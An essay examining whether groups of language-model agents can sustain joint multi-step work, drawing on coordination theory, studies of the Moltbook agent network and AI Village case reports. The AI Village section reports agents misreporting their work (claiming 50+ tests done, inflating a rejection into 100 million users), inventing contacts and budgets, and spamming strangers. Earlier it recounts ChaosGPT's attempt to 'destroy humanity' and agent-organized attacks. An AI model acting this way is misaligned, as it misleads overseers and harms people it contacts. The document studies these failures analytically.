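# Can groups of language-model agents coordinate sustained multi-step pursuit of a shared goal?

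## What it means for agents to pursue a goal together

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and gives it tools, so the model can act, see the result and act again. Since 2025, companies and researchers have run such agents in groups, from a handful to thousands at once, on software, mathematics, games and online discussion. These groups produce a lot of text and code, but a common claim is that they can do little else, and that they cannot carry a joint project through many steps that depend on one another.

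People claimed that language-model agents could pursue goals before there were groups of such agents. In the spring of 2023, the open-source program Auto-GPT let a user type one high-level goal and left the model to write a step-by-step plan and carry it out. BabyAGI, a similar program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, began as an attempt to have GPT-4 run a company by itself and later became an agent for smaller tasks, Nakajima told Fortune (2023). Another user told an Auto-GPT agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other agents as research assistants. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, its only effect on the world was two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* treated the long-run danger as serious but noted that such agents "struggle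 with long-term planning and repeat their own mistakes."

The claim resurfaced in early 2026, this time about groups, with Moltbook, a social network whose users are agents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the agents "self-organizing" in a post that *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), found them "much better at founding things than continuing them" and suspected that they lacked stamina. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person four hours. Alexander asked how agents like that could organize a strike planned for a month later.

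A group of agents can fail at a long project because its members can't sustain their own work or because they coordinate badly, and much of the argument about agent groups confuses the two. If each agent loses track of its own work after a few hours, the group will fail at long projects however well its members cooperate, since small chances of error compound along a chain of dependent steps. Better models should fix that problem, but they might help much less if the agents coordinate badly.

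### Why an agent forgets

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and any memory. Memory matters a lot on long projects because a model can keep track of its work only through the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The model can't use earlier work that falls outside the window unless the harness brings it back.

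Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the harness used in AI Village, a long-running experiment with a small group of agents. Each session opens with a prompt containing the agent's identity, tools and goal, the other agents' recent messages, and the contents of its memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

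Summarizing can cause two kinds of error. An agent may forget that it did something and do it again, or it may inherit a conclusion, such as that someone has fixed a certain fault, without the doubts originally attached to it. The second error is harder to catch, and it spreads in a group because other agents read the conclusion and build on it. Longer context windows delay summarizing, but as Kozobarich points out, an agent still has to decide what matters and what a later session will need.

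### Coordination and dependencies

Suppose someone asks ten agents to email a thousand people about a charity. Each takes a hundred addresses. If one agent crashes, the other nine can still send their nine hundred emails, and no agent needs to track another's progress.

Suppose ten agents have to put on a public reading. The invitations need a date, the date depends on the venue, the venue requires a deposit, and the author is free on Thursday but not on Friday. If the venue cancels, half of the finished work is wrong. Somebody has to notice, tell the agents whose work is affected, and get it redone.

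The two jobs differ in their dependencies. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", and observed that activities with no dependencies between them need no coordination. Their survey, which drew on computer science, economics and the study of organizations, matched kinds of dependency to the processes that handle them. Activities may compete for a limited resource, such as the deposit money. A budget, a queue, a manager's decision or bidding can determine who gets it. Assigning tasks is also a form of resource allocation, because a worker's time is limited. Activities that must happen at the same time, or must not, need a schedule. When one activity uses what another produces, the producing activity must finish first, its product must reach the activity that needs it, and the product must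 be in a usable form. For example, an agent that prints badges can't use a finished guest list if it never receives the list or can't read the file.

Even the email job has a dependency in this broad sense, since two agents should not write to the same person, but dividing the list once at the start removes it. Projects become hard when they have prerequisites, where one agent's step cannot succeed until another agent's step has succeeded. This narrow sense of "dependency" is the useful one for groups of agents.

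It also gives a workable meaning to "spam": a large volume of output whose pieces neither build on one another nor serve a joint result. Quantity alone does not make output spam, since a thousand invitations can serve a reading that has a room and a date. If nobody booked a room, the invitations are spam, however well the agents wrote them.

### Three things people call a shared goal

People use "shared goal" for at least three situations. In the first, someone gives every agent the same instruction, as with the emails, so each has its own copy of the goal and can succeed or fail alone. In the second, agents with different users happen to have similar goals. In the third, the members of a group are jointly committed to one outcome, and they adjust to one another and help when part of the work is going badly.

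Acting together and acting separately can look alike from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make exactly the same movements as part of a dance performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributed the difference to their intentions. A practical difference is easier to observe. If one dancer stumbles, the others have a reason to adapt, while the people running from the rain can keep going.

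The computer scientists Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, used the example of a convoy to try to say what holds such a group together. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy, which is teamwork, with ordinary traffic, which is coordinated by signs and rules but is not teamwork. In the convoy, driver A leads driver B, who does not know the way home. Each intends to do their part and knows that the other does too, but this is not enough to keep them together. If A realizes that A does not know where B lives either, A no longer has a reason to lead and may speed off. The convoy can also break up when both drivers still have reason to continue, because each may suspect that the other does not. For example, if B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now recognizes the road, and drive on.

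A natural repair is to treat the team as one big agent that keeps its goal until it believes the goal achieved or impossible. That fails as well, because one member can find out privately that the goal is hopeless while the team as a whole does not know it. Levesque and colleagues therefore defined a "joint persistent goal" *p*, which two agents hold for a reason *q*, as follows:

$$\mathrm{JPG}(p,q) = \mathrm{MB}(\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{MG}(p) \wedge \mathrm{UNTIL}\big[\mathrm{MB}(p) \vee \mathrm{MB}(\Box\neg p) \vee \mathrm{MB}(\neg q)\big]\,\mathrm{WMG}(p)$$

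MB stands for mutual belief (both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on), MG for a mutual goal, and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. Both agents believe that *p* is not yet true, and both want it to be. The last part means that each can count on the other to have at least a "weak goal" (the W in WMG) until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved or impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it is gone. An agent has a weak goal if it still wants *p*, or if it has privately learned that *p* is achieved or impossible and now aims to let the other know.

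The definition implies a duty to communicate. An agent that finds the venue closed may stop trying to hold the reading there, but it must still make sure the others know. This lets an agent that can't see what its partners are doing keep working, because they would tell it if the work had become pointless. The proof assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, and that an agent never changes its mind after judging a goal impossible. These are large assumptions for agents that rely on summaries of their own past. An agent whose summary omits the line about the venue has broken the commitment without deciding to.

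The philosopher Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions that together suffice for a shared intention, using a trip to Boston as the example. First, each of us intends that we go together. Second, each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, so forcing you into the trunk of my car and driving you there does not count. Third, each intends that our detailed plans fit together and that we respond to each other on the way. Fourth, each of us keeps the intention only as long as the other does, other things equal. Fifth, all of this is more or less in the open between us. Because of the third condition, two people who both intend to paint the house, one all green and the other all purple, do not yet share an intention to paint it.

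Mutual help follows from these conditions. If I intend that *we* get to Boston and you cannot manage your luggage, my intention gives me a reason to carry some of it. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists commitment to mutual support as a defining feature of Bratman's earlier account, along with mutual responsiveness and commitment to the joint activity.

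Bratman's account leaves open that language models could pursue a goal together even if they have no beliefs or intentions. He presents his conditions only as sufficient, and allows that different psychological mechanisms could play the same role. We can look for evidence of that role in the agents' logs by checking whether an agent that hit an obstacle reported it, whether the others changed their plans, and whether any of them took over the stuck agent's part. These checks don't require settling what the model "really" wants.

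In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), Bratman limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Many teams of agents fall outside that limit because one agent directs the others. A helper that receives one small piece of a program may contribute to the team's goal without sharing it, like the graduate student in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example who does rocket research on space-race money but does not care about the space race.

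It seems sensible to call a goal shared if all members of a group work toward the same outcome, whether someone assigned it or they adopted it. How much the members themselves do to sustain that work is a separate question. An orchestra's performance is good evidence that a group can finish a symphony, but weaker evidence of what the players would do without the conductor.

### How a group can be organized

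A lead agent can split the work, hand the parts to helpers and assemble the results. Alternatively, the agents can deal with each other as peers. Malone and Crowston describe an early peer scheme for computer networks, in which a machine with a task to give away broadcasts an announcement, others bid for it, and the first machine picks a winner. The two also report that formal models predict central assignment needs fewer messages to coordinate than a decentralized market but is more vulnerable when a processor fails.

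With language-model agents, it can also be difficult to find out what went wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in a mesh of peers, a failure may pass through several delegations before it surfaces. It recommends that every task carry an identifying tag through every delegation, because tracing the cause otherwise becomes intractable.

Agents can also work through a shared store that all of them can read and write, such as a message board, a database or a code repository, without addressing each other. An earlier form of this design is the "blackboard system". The first was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976, according to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. In a blackboard system, specialist programs monitor a common record of the problem and add partial solutions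 when they can. Each addition may allow another specialist to contribute, and a control component decides which one goes next.

Researchers have rebuilt the blackboard design with language models. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the agents have no separate memories and communicate only through the board, which one agent checks for contradictions. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) keeps a main agent, but it posts requests instead of giving orders, and the helper agents decide whether they have anything to offer. In one case, three of eight did. In another, the blackboard system found the right data file and the right answer, 60, while a version whose lead agent gave orders misread the request, opened the wrong file and answered 74. This single example illustrates how a lead agent's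 misunderstanding can make the whole team fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a more telling case, which arose by accident. Ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks spent four days directing coding agents to build a system that helps an airline recover from disruptions. The agents kept their plans as files in the code repository and were instructed to exchange changes constantly to avoid broken builds. One agent was writing an evaluator, which judges whether a recovery plan is valid. Another was writing the search for recovery plans, which needs the evaluator and so strictly depended on the first agent's work. The agents began to use the plan files to manage this dependency. One marked a line as in progress, and the other left that line alone. When the first finished, the second could see that it was free to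 proceed and had notes on how the finished part worked. Later, the constant changes overloaded the build system, so the engineers had the agents share their work less often, and the progress updates stopped. Edwards-Alexander doubts that the same prompts would reliably produce the behavior again.

### Five questions to ask of any group

We can compare cases as different as a social network and a team writing a proof by answering the same five questions about each. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the emails and the reading.

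| Question | Ten agents send emails | Ten agents put on a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A person, who gave each agent the same instruction | A person who asked for one event, or the agents themselves |
| Who made the plan? | Whoever divided the list | A lead agent or the group, which had to revise it when the venue canceled |
| How did the agents share project state? | They had no need to | Through a common document with the venue, the date, and who was doing what |
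| How did anyone check success? | By counting sent emails | By seeing whether an audience and an author met in one room |
| What did the group achieve? | A thousand separate emails | One event, to which every part was necessary |

The goal and the plan have separate rows because they can come from different sources. A person may set the goal and leave the agents to split, order and assign the steps and to revise the plan when something fails. A goal can also come from work already under way. Malone and Crowston note that people sometimes discover that what they are already doing could, with small additions, achieve a new goal. Agents that arrive at a joint goal this way have formed it themselves, unlike agents that were assigned one.

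Project state means what the group has done, what is under way, who is doing it and what remains. How success is checked matters because, Kozobarich reports, agents with open-ended goals often cannot tell when they are done and substitute signals of their own. A programmer's test suite shows within minutes whether code works, so the agent does not have to make that judgment itself, but no comparable check exists for a good reading.

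The natural comparison for the group's results is what one agent could achieve with the same task and a similar budget. One persistent agent could probably also book the room, invite the author and write the invitations.

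## Moltbook: many agents, many posts, little joint work

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents. Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026 after building most of it with help from his own AI assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", comment, reply and vote while their owners watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and appeared to be inventing a private language. If large numbers and free conversation were enough to get agents working together, the agents on Moltbook should have done so.

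### How the heartbeat kept agents posting

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that stays active on its owner's computer. Its "heartbeat" scheduler wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents join Moltbook. An owner installs a file of instructions from the site and confirms the account by email and with a post on X. Instructions in the file have the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat. From then on, the agent keeps downloading and following a second checklist from Moltbook's server, which has it read the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. On February 5 the site shortened the interval between these check-ins from about four hours to 30 minutes.

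An agent could therefore post dozens of times a day without anyone asking it to. Comment counts mean little for the same reason. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a security investigation, describes posts with as many as 113,000 comments. Popular posts stayed at the top of the feed for weeks, and agents fetched them again at each heartbeat and added more comments.

### Replies that went nowhere

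Whether agents answered one another is a better measure than how much they posted. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) mapped who replied to whom in a public archive of the site's first nine days, which covered 27,269 agents and 345,580 comments. Of these comments, 88.8% responded to the original post rather than to another comment, and no chain of replies went more than four deep. Of the 148,273 pairs of agents that had any contact, only 4.1% had replied to each other.

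Zerhoudi and colleagues got a similar figure, 3.3%, from 40 days of data and 6.7 million comments. They cite 22% to 60% for human platforms. They also found that in 91.4% of threads with comments, the original poster never added one. On Reddit, posters take part in roughly 30% to 40% of their own threads. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a direct comparison of the two sites, likewise describes Moltbook's exchanges as mostly one-way broadcasts. This is a particular problem for joint work, because an agent that asks for help can't use an answer it never reads.

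Some of these numbers slightly overstate how flat the threads were. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no replies to comments in 85.6% of threads, but the typical thread in their data had only two commenters, and their crawler missed some nested replies. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were completely flat. The longest chain in a typical thread of that size was three comments, and bigger threads were wider but hardly any deeper. De Marzo and colleagues also found that activity was spread as unequally as it is among people, and that interest in a post faded with age much as it does on Twitter. I would expect both patterns in any crowd reading a common feed, so neither is much evidence about whether the agents cooperated.

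Zhang and colleagues write that agents developed governance, economies and organized religion within three to five days, but they detected these by searching for keywords, which would also match posts that only mention them. The lobster religion's submolt had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, and 47.3% of all submolts went inactive within an hour of their creation. This fits Alexander's impression that the agents were better at starting things than continuing them.

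For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 Moltbook posts from about 39,500 accounts over 17 days, then grouped the 4,943 usable posts with more than 50 comments by subject. Systems for coordinating multiple agents ranked fourth, with 97 posts. The researchers also had a language model classify the full set for harm. It marked 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labeled "manipulative", a category the researchers warn may be too broad. It marked only 1.48% of all posts as explicitly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords.

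### Looking for roles and joint problem-solving

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for cooperation more directly. They used three weeks of data on 90,704 agents to study whether the agents specialized, how information spread among them, and whether they solved technical problems together.

To look for specialization, Yee and Koh described each agent by five features of its place in the network, such as how many others it replied to and how often it linked groups that were otherwise separate. A clustering program then sorted the agents into six groups, one of which, the barely active agents, held 93.5% of the total. The groups were statistically well separated, but Yee and Koh acknowledge that this mostly reflects the gap between the few active agents and everyone else. An agent's position in a reply network is also limited evidence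 of its role, since it doesn't show whether, for example, one agent wrote code while another tested it.

To measure how information spread, they traced phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by different agents. They found 10,323 such cascades, 97% of which were memes or other repeated text. Only 317 involved skills and six involved behavior. Repeated exposure made an agent more likely to adopt a phrase, but each further exposure had less effect. Some of these cascades may be coincidences, since two agents can easily use the same two words independently.

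The third test comes closest to measuring joint work. Yee and Koh selected the 164 of 60,045 technical threads that had at least three agents, at least five comments and a technical keyword, and that lasted at least half an hour. They scored each thread from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for containing code, up to 0.3 for the quality of the comments (judged by length and emotional tone), 0.2 for tests and 0.2 for code that parses. Eleven threads, or 6.7%, reached the passing score of 0.5. On average, the 164 threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length in the same submolts.

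I don't think this shows that working together made the agents worse. The single-agent threads were about other problems, and as Yee and Koh say, the problems that drew several agents may have been harder. The score is also flawed because a thread without code can get at most 0.3, so three agents that found a bug by talking it through would have failed automatically. The small number of collaborative threads is more informative than their scores. Even by a fairly generous definition, only about one technical thread in 370 was a collaboration.

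### Asking for cooperation and getting silence

In all of these studies, researchers watched what agents did unprompted. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead posted requests through accounts that looked like ordinary agents. They set tasks at three levels of difficulty to test whether the group could do better than its best member alone.

The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. No agent commented on 98.4% of them. Thirty-five questions got comments, and 11.4% of those had at least one comment with the right answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models commonly used in OpenClaw agents, scored 14.3% and 20.0% on the same 35 questions by themselves.

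The middle level used grade-school arithmetic problems, with the facts an agent had to combine split among several accounts. One account might ask for a basketball player's total score over four years, while others gave the number of games and the points per game in separate comments. Of the 103 problems, 93 got no response from other agents. In the other 10 threads, agents made 12 attempts at a solution, and 11 were correct.

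The easiest task was counting. A post gave a number and a rule, such as adding two, and each agent only had to write the next number. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no reply. The other 15 received 17 comments, of which six continued the count correctly and ten were spam or off topic.

Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was participation rather than ability. The arithmetic result supports them, although 12 attempts is a small sample and the agents that chose to try may have been more capable than the rest. Agents may also have stayed silent because they never saw the posts, not because they declined to reply. Zenity Labs found that spam could push a new post off the list of the 15 newest in under a minute. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of all posts on the site got no comments, and that posts by accounts without a reputation did especially badly, so the counting posts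 did not do much worse than ordinary ones. Poor visibility can't explain the ten irrelevant replies, however, since those agents had found the thread.

The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports a similar test from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Researchers planted 45 posts asking which users and posts were influential. Fifteen got comments, and only five of those got comments that named a user or post, mostly incorrectly. The study also found that commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect on what an agent later wrote.

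### Did the agents just follow the checklist?

Zerhoudi and colleagues think the instructions explain much of this. They recovered 41 old copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, identified six changes, and compared activity before and after each one. They conclude that agents follow the explicit steps in the checklist and ignore general advice. For example, the files had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, yet 97.3% of comments got no upvotes.

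The evidence for this rule is mixed. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. But a website can enforce such a limit itself, so the drop doesn't show that agents chose to comply. After the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main forum, the number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Most of the drop therefore came from a general decline in posting.

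The best test came around March 1, when Moltbook rewrote the checklist. Moltbook now told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and the number of posts fell by 48%. It also told them to upvote what they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. It made replying to activity on their own posts the first priority. Just before the change, agents took part in 13.1% of the threads they had started, compared with 12.7% in the four days of data after it.

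The checklist strongly affected how much agents posted, but adding one step did not get them to hold conversations, at least not within four days. Before March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to their own posts. Agents may have abandoned threads because they lacked stamina, as Alexander suspected, or because their instructions did not include returning to them, and an outside observer could not tell which.

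### Token promotion and human hands

The best evidence of agents acting together is the large number of posts about cryptocurrency. The Decoder notes that promotion of memecoin-like tokens spread quickly across thousands of posts, which the researchers took as a sign that agents can coordinate fast when they have a direct incentive. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated messages for "minting" tokens, or creating new units of them, made up 64.1% of the posts in the main forum.

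This was a lot of activity in a common direction, but each message was a short line of code requesting units of a token, and an agent could post it without waiting for anyone else's work. It resembles the ten agents sending emails much more than the ten agents putting on a reading. Some of it also had a single source. Zhang and colleagues found one identical minting message 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and signs of shared operators, such as numbered names and duplicate text, in 13.7% of all agents. On January 31, one account published 4,999 posts in a minute with the slogan "AI Agents United", according to 10a Labs, and a single person was probably behind them.

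People wrote the files that set their agents' personalities and habits, and they could tell an agent to publish an exact text. For a time, they could also post as anyone else's agent, because Moltbook had left its database unprotected. The security company Wiz examined that database and found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents.

Li tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous by measuring how regularly each account posted. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and a person's interventions would make them less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, so a perfectly regular account scores 0. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced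 and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the site's viral episodes, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

As support, Li points to a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterward. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

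There are other reasons to distrust the 15.3%. The content of the posts and the owners' profiles had no significant relation to the timing scores. Five days earlier, a version of Li's paper with less data and a lower minimum number of posts had put the autonomous share at 26.5%. Because the heartbeat changed, an agent that posted on schedule, every four hours for a week and then every half hour for another week, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts they examined, but with typical gaps of under four minutes, and concluded that these were scripts. The low share of clearly autonomous accounts is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents acted alone, but it is a reason to doubt what anyone observed on Moltbook, including the failures as well as the religion and the manifestos. If scripts wrote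 most of the comments, they are partly responsible for how empty the comments were.

### What the case can support

Moltbook shows that putting many agents in one place is not enough to make them work together. It is much weaker evidence that they can't. Nobody gave these agents a common goal, so they had nothing to plan and no way to check success. They got no reward for a joint result, or even for taking part. The feed was technically a shared store, but a terrible one for project state, because spam could bury a useful message within minutes.

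The agents' memory is harder to assess. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had no memory that lasted between sessions, while 10a Labs mentions a memory file that OpenClaw agents use for continuity. An agent with such a file would still have had to record what it had promised and to whom, and the checklist gave it little reason to make promises.

A fair test would give half of the agents on Moltbook a goal, a list of open tasks and a way to tell whether the work was done, but nobody ran one. A message board does not in itself prevent coordination, since agents with related tasks later used one to organize an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

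Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on March 10, 2026, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported, and hired its team. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a company spokesperson praising its "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Meta also liked that the site tied each agent to a human owner, The Decoder reports. The site kept running, and De Marzo and colleagues followed it until October 6, by which time it had accumulated 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Weekly active agents had fallen from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that, and only a few dozen new agents were joining each day. Those that remained still wrote about 10,000 posts a day. In both February and August, most posts stopped getting comments within a few hours.

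## AI Village: small teams given one goal for days or weeks

AI Village gives its agents a shared goal, which agents on Moltbook lacked. The nonprofit Sage started it in April 2025 with four agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. The four were a trial of an idea from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*).

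Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a memory file, and all of them share a group chat. Only one copy of each model takes part, and it keeps its memory from one goal to the next. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 16 goals and 19 models between April and December of that year, with 20 to 80 hours of running time per goal. The staff announce a goal in the chat and then mostly leave the agents alone. As of June 2026, they sent one to four further messages a week, according to *How the AI Village works* by Binksmith, the project's co-creator. In the first months, viewers could also write in the chat, so the early results partly reflect their help and pranks.

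### Two thousand dollars and 23 guests

The first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible. In a little over a month, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. They had hoped for $3,500 for each, according to *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, their appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. The appeal reported 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and nine for the Malaria Consortium.

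The agents divided the publicity by social media platform, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a campaign going, on Twitter. o1 took Reddit and spent its time earning the points it needed to post there, until Reddit suspended it as a bot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also set up the first donation page, sent a press release and hosted a question-and-answer session. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a donation page at the same time but failed, and the agents duplicated each other's work on tracking donations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore have produced much of the team's result.

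It is also unclear how much the campaign itself mattered. Tekofsky (2026) writes in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the money came from people who were following the experiment. An outside observer raises the possibility, in the forum post *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, that some of these donors gave out of pity.

For their second goal, the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. This closely resembles the public reading in the first section, and the agents had the same trouble with the venue. *Season 2 Recap*, from AI Digest, the Sage project that runs the Village, describes how GPT-4.1 wrote the story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides and o3 was responsible for finding a venue. o3 invented a budget and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. Sonnet began negotiating with another venue, then learned that it cost $7,500,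 which the agents did not have.

Eventually the staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a park, which removed the one dependency holding up everything else. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet immediately made a sign-up form and advertised the event. Twenty-three people came on June 18, 2025.

The agents produced the story, slides, website and publicity, and Sonnet fixed the sign-up form after someone reported that it didn't work. The staff supplied a person to stream the event. Larissa Schiavo, who had answered a request Sonnet posted on Twitter, ran the event on site and read the slides aloud. The agents built on one another's work, since Sonnet needed GPT-4.1's story, but they failed at the hardest step and would probably have kept failing without help.

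### Four shops and hundreds of thank-you notes

Next, the staff had the agents compete to make the most profit from merchandise. Claude Opus 4 won with $126 on 24 orders, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with $68, o3 with $39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with $22, according to Binksmith's tally in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). The agents tracked their own sales poorly. o3 counted no sales when it had eight orders, and Opus counted 40 orders, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. A language model wrote that account, which also states that Gemini never listed a product, although Gemini had sold four orders. The Village's AI-written summaries therefore call for caution.

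Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that viewers solved the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and Binksmith lent his details for identity checks. Opus clicked a "Create store" button for more than 75 minutes before a viewer worked out that its store name was too long. Other viewers reported a boom in squirrel merchandise, and Gemini switched to squirrel designs. The staff closed the chat to viewers midway through the contest. The agents kept giving each other technical advice even though they were rivals, but they ran four separate shops, and none needed another's work to succeed.

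The "random acts of kindness" goal of December 2025 also had few dependencies. Binksmith asked ten agents to do as many kind acts as they could between them. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, and he urged the agents to try different things. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents quickly divided the work: Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in AI, Claude Opus 4.5 would thank maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs. But several agents ended up sending thank-you emails to strangers. By Christmas Day, Haiku had counted 157 acts.

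One of Opus's emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed how this happened from the logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. Opus found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change. Its session then ended three times before it could send the email, first after it had filled in the address, then after the subject, and then after the text. Each time, Opus noted what it had done and what remained, and the next session continued from there. After about six minutes it clicked "Send", saw the number of sent emails rise from 58 to 59, and declared the act complete.

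Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop" to the thank-you note he received. The programmer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not kindness.

Opus had kept track of its progress across four sessions, which many earlier agents could not do reliably, but the agents' elaborate checks only confirmed that an email had been sent. They had almost no evidence that anyone wanted one. Apart from Binksmith's instruction, these mistakes were the agents' own, since nobody reviewed the emails. Willison thought this lack of review was the real problem. Binksmith told the agents to stop emailing strangers and acknowledged that he should have done so during an earlier goal. By June 2026, agents needed the staff's approval to contact anyone who had not contacted them first.

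### How the same mistakes came back

The invented fact that wasted the most time in 2025 was a mailing list of 93 contacts. While planning the park event, o3 referred to this nonexistent list and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and created an empty one. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although people in the chat repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. The other agents tended to accept o3's claims without checking them and write them into their memories, so an error that would have misled one agent working alone wasted more than eight hours of every agent's time.

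A false claim could also grow as agents passed it on. In October 2025, while working on a goal to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web page that checks which benefits a person can get. They offered it to charities, and Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents first recorded this reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and eventually told other organizations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people. Tekofsky reports that the agents tried to send about 300 emails during this goal and a later one. Most went to addresses the agents had made up.

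True information often got lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro made better pictures for the park event than any the team used. It tried to paste one into the chat as text, but the chat cut it off. It then emailed one to the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini gave up and forgot the pictures existed. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their memory and never tweet again. Agents can now search a history of the Village, but an agent must first realize that it has forgotten something.

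Ordinary web pages caused a surprising share of the trouble. Gemini spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for its shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded each failure in its memory as a software fault, so it expected the next failure to be a software fault too. It then published a "plea for help" from a trapped AI, and its complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers.

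Agents also announced success too early. In July 2025 the staff asked them to design a set of tests and take them, and Claude Opus 4 reported completing more than 50 when it had done only a fraction of that number. AI Digest's AI-written timeline still credits it with the full number. In September, the agents ran an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They recruited 39 of the 126 people they wanted, then discovered that they had never built the different versions participants were supposed to compare, so recruiting more people would not have helped.

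These agents had plenty of plans. In August 2025, during a holiday when they could do as they liked, they began with a scavenger hunt for people. Kozobarich reports that within five minutes they had expanded it to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a timetable across 24 time zones. They then lost two days because only o3 could open the project's online form.

### Newer models in 2026

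By summer 2026 the Village had 27 agents, and the staff usually put the strongest model from each leading company in a separate chat room. They had also repeated two of the original goals, though the results may not be directly comparable.

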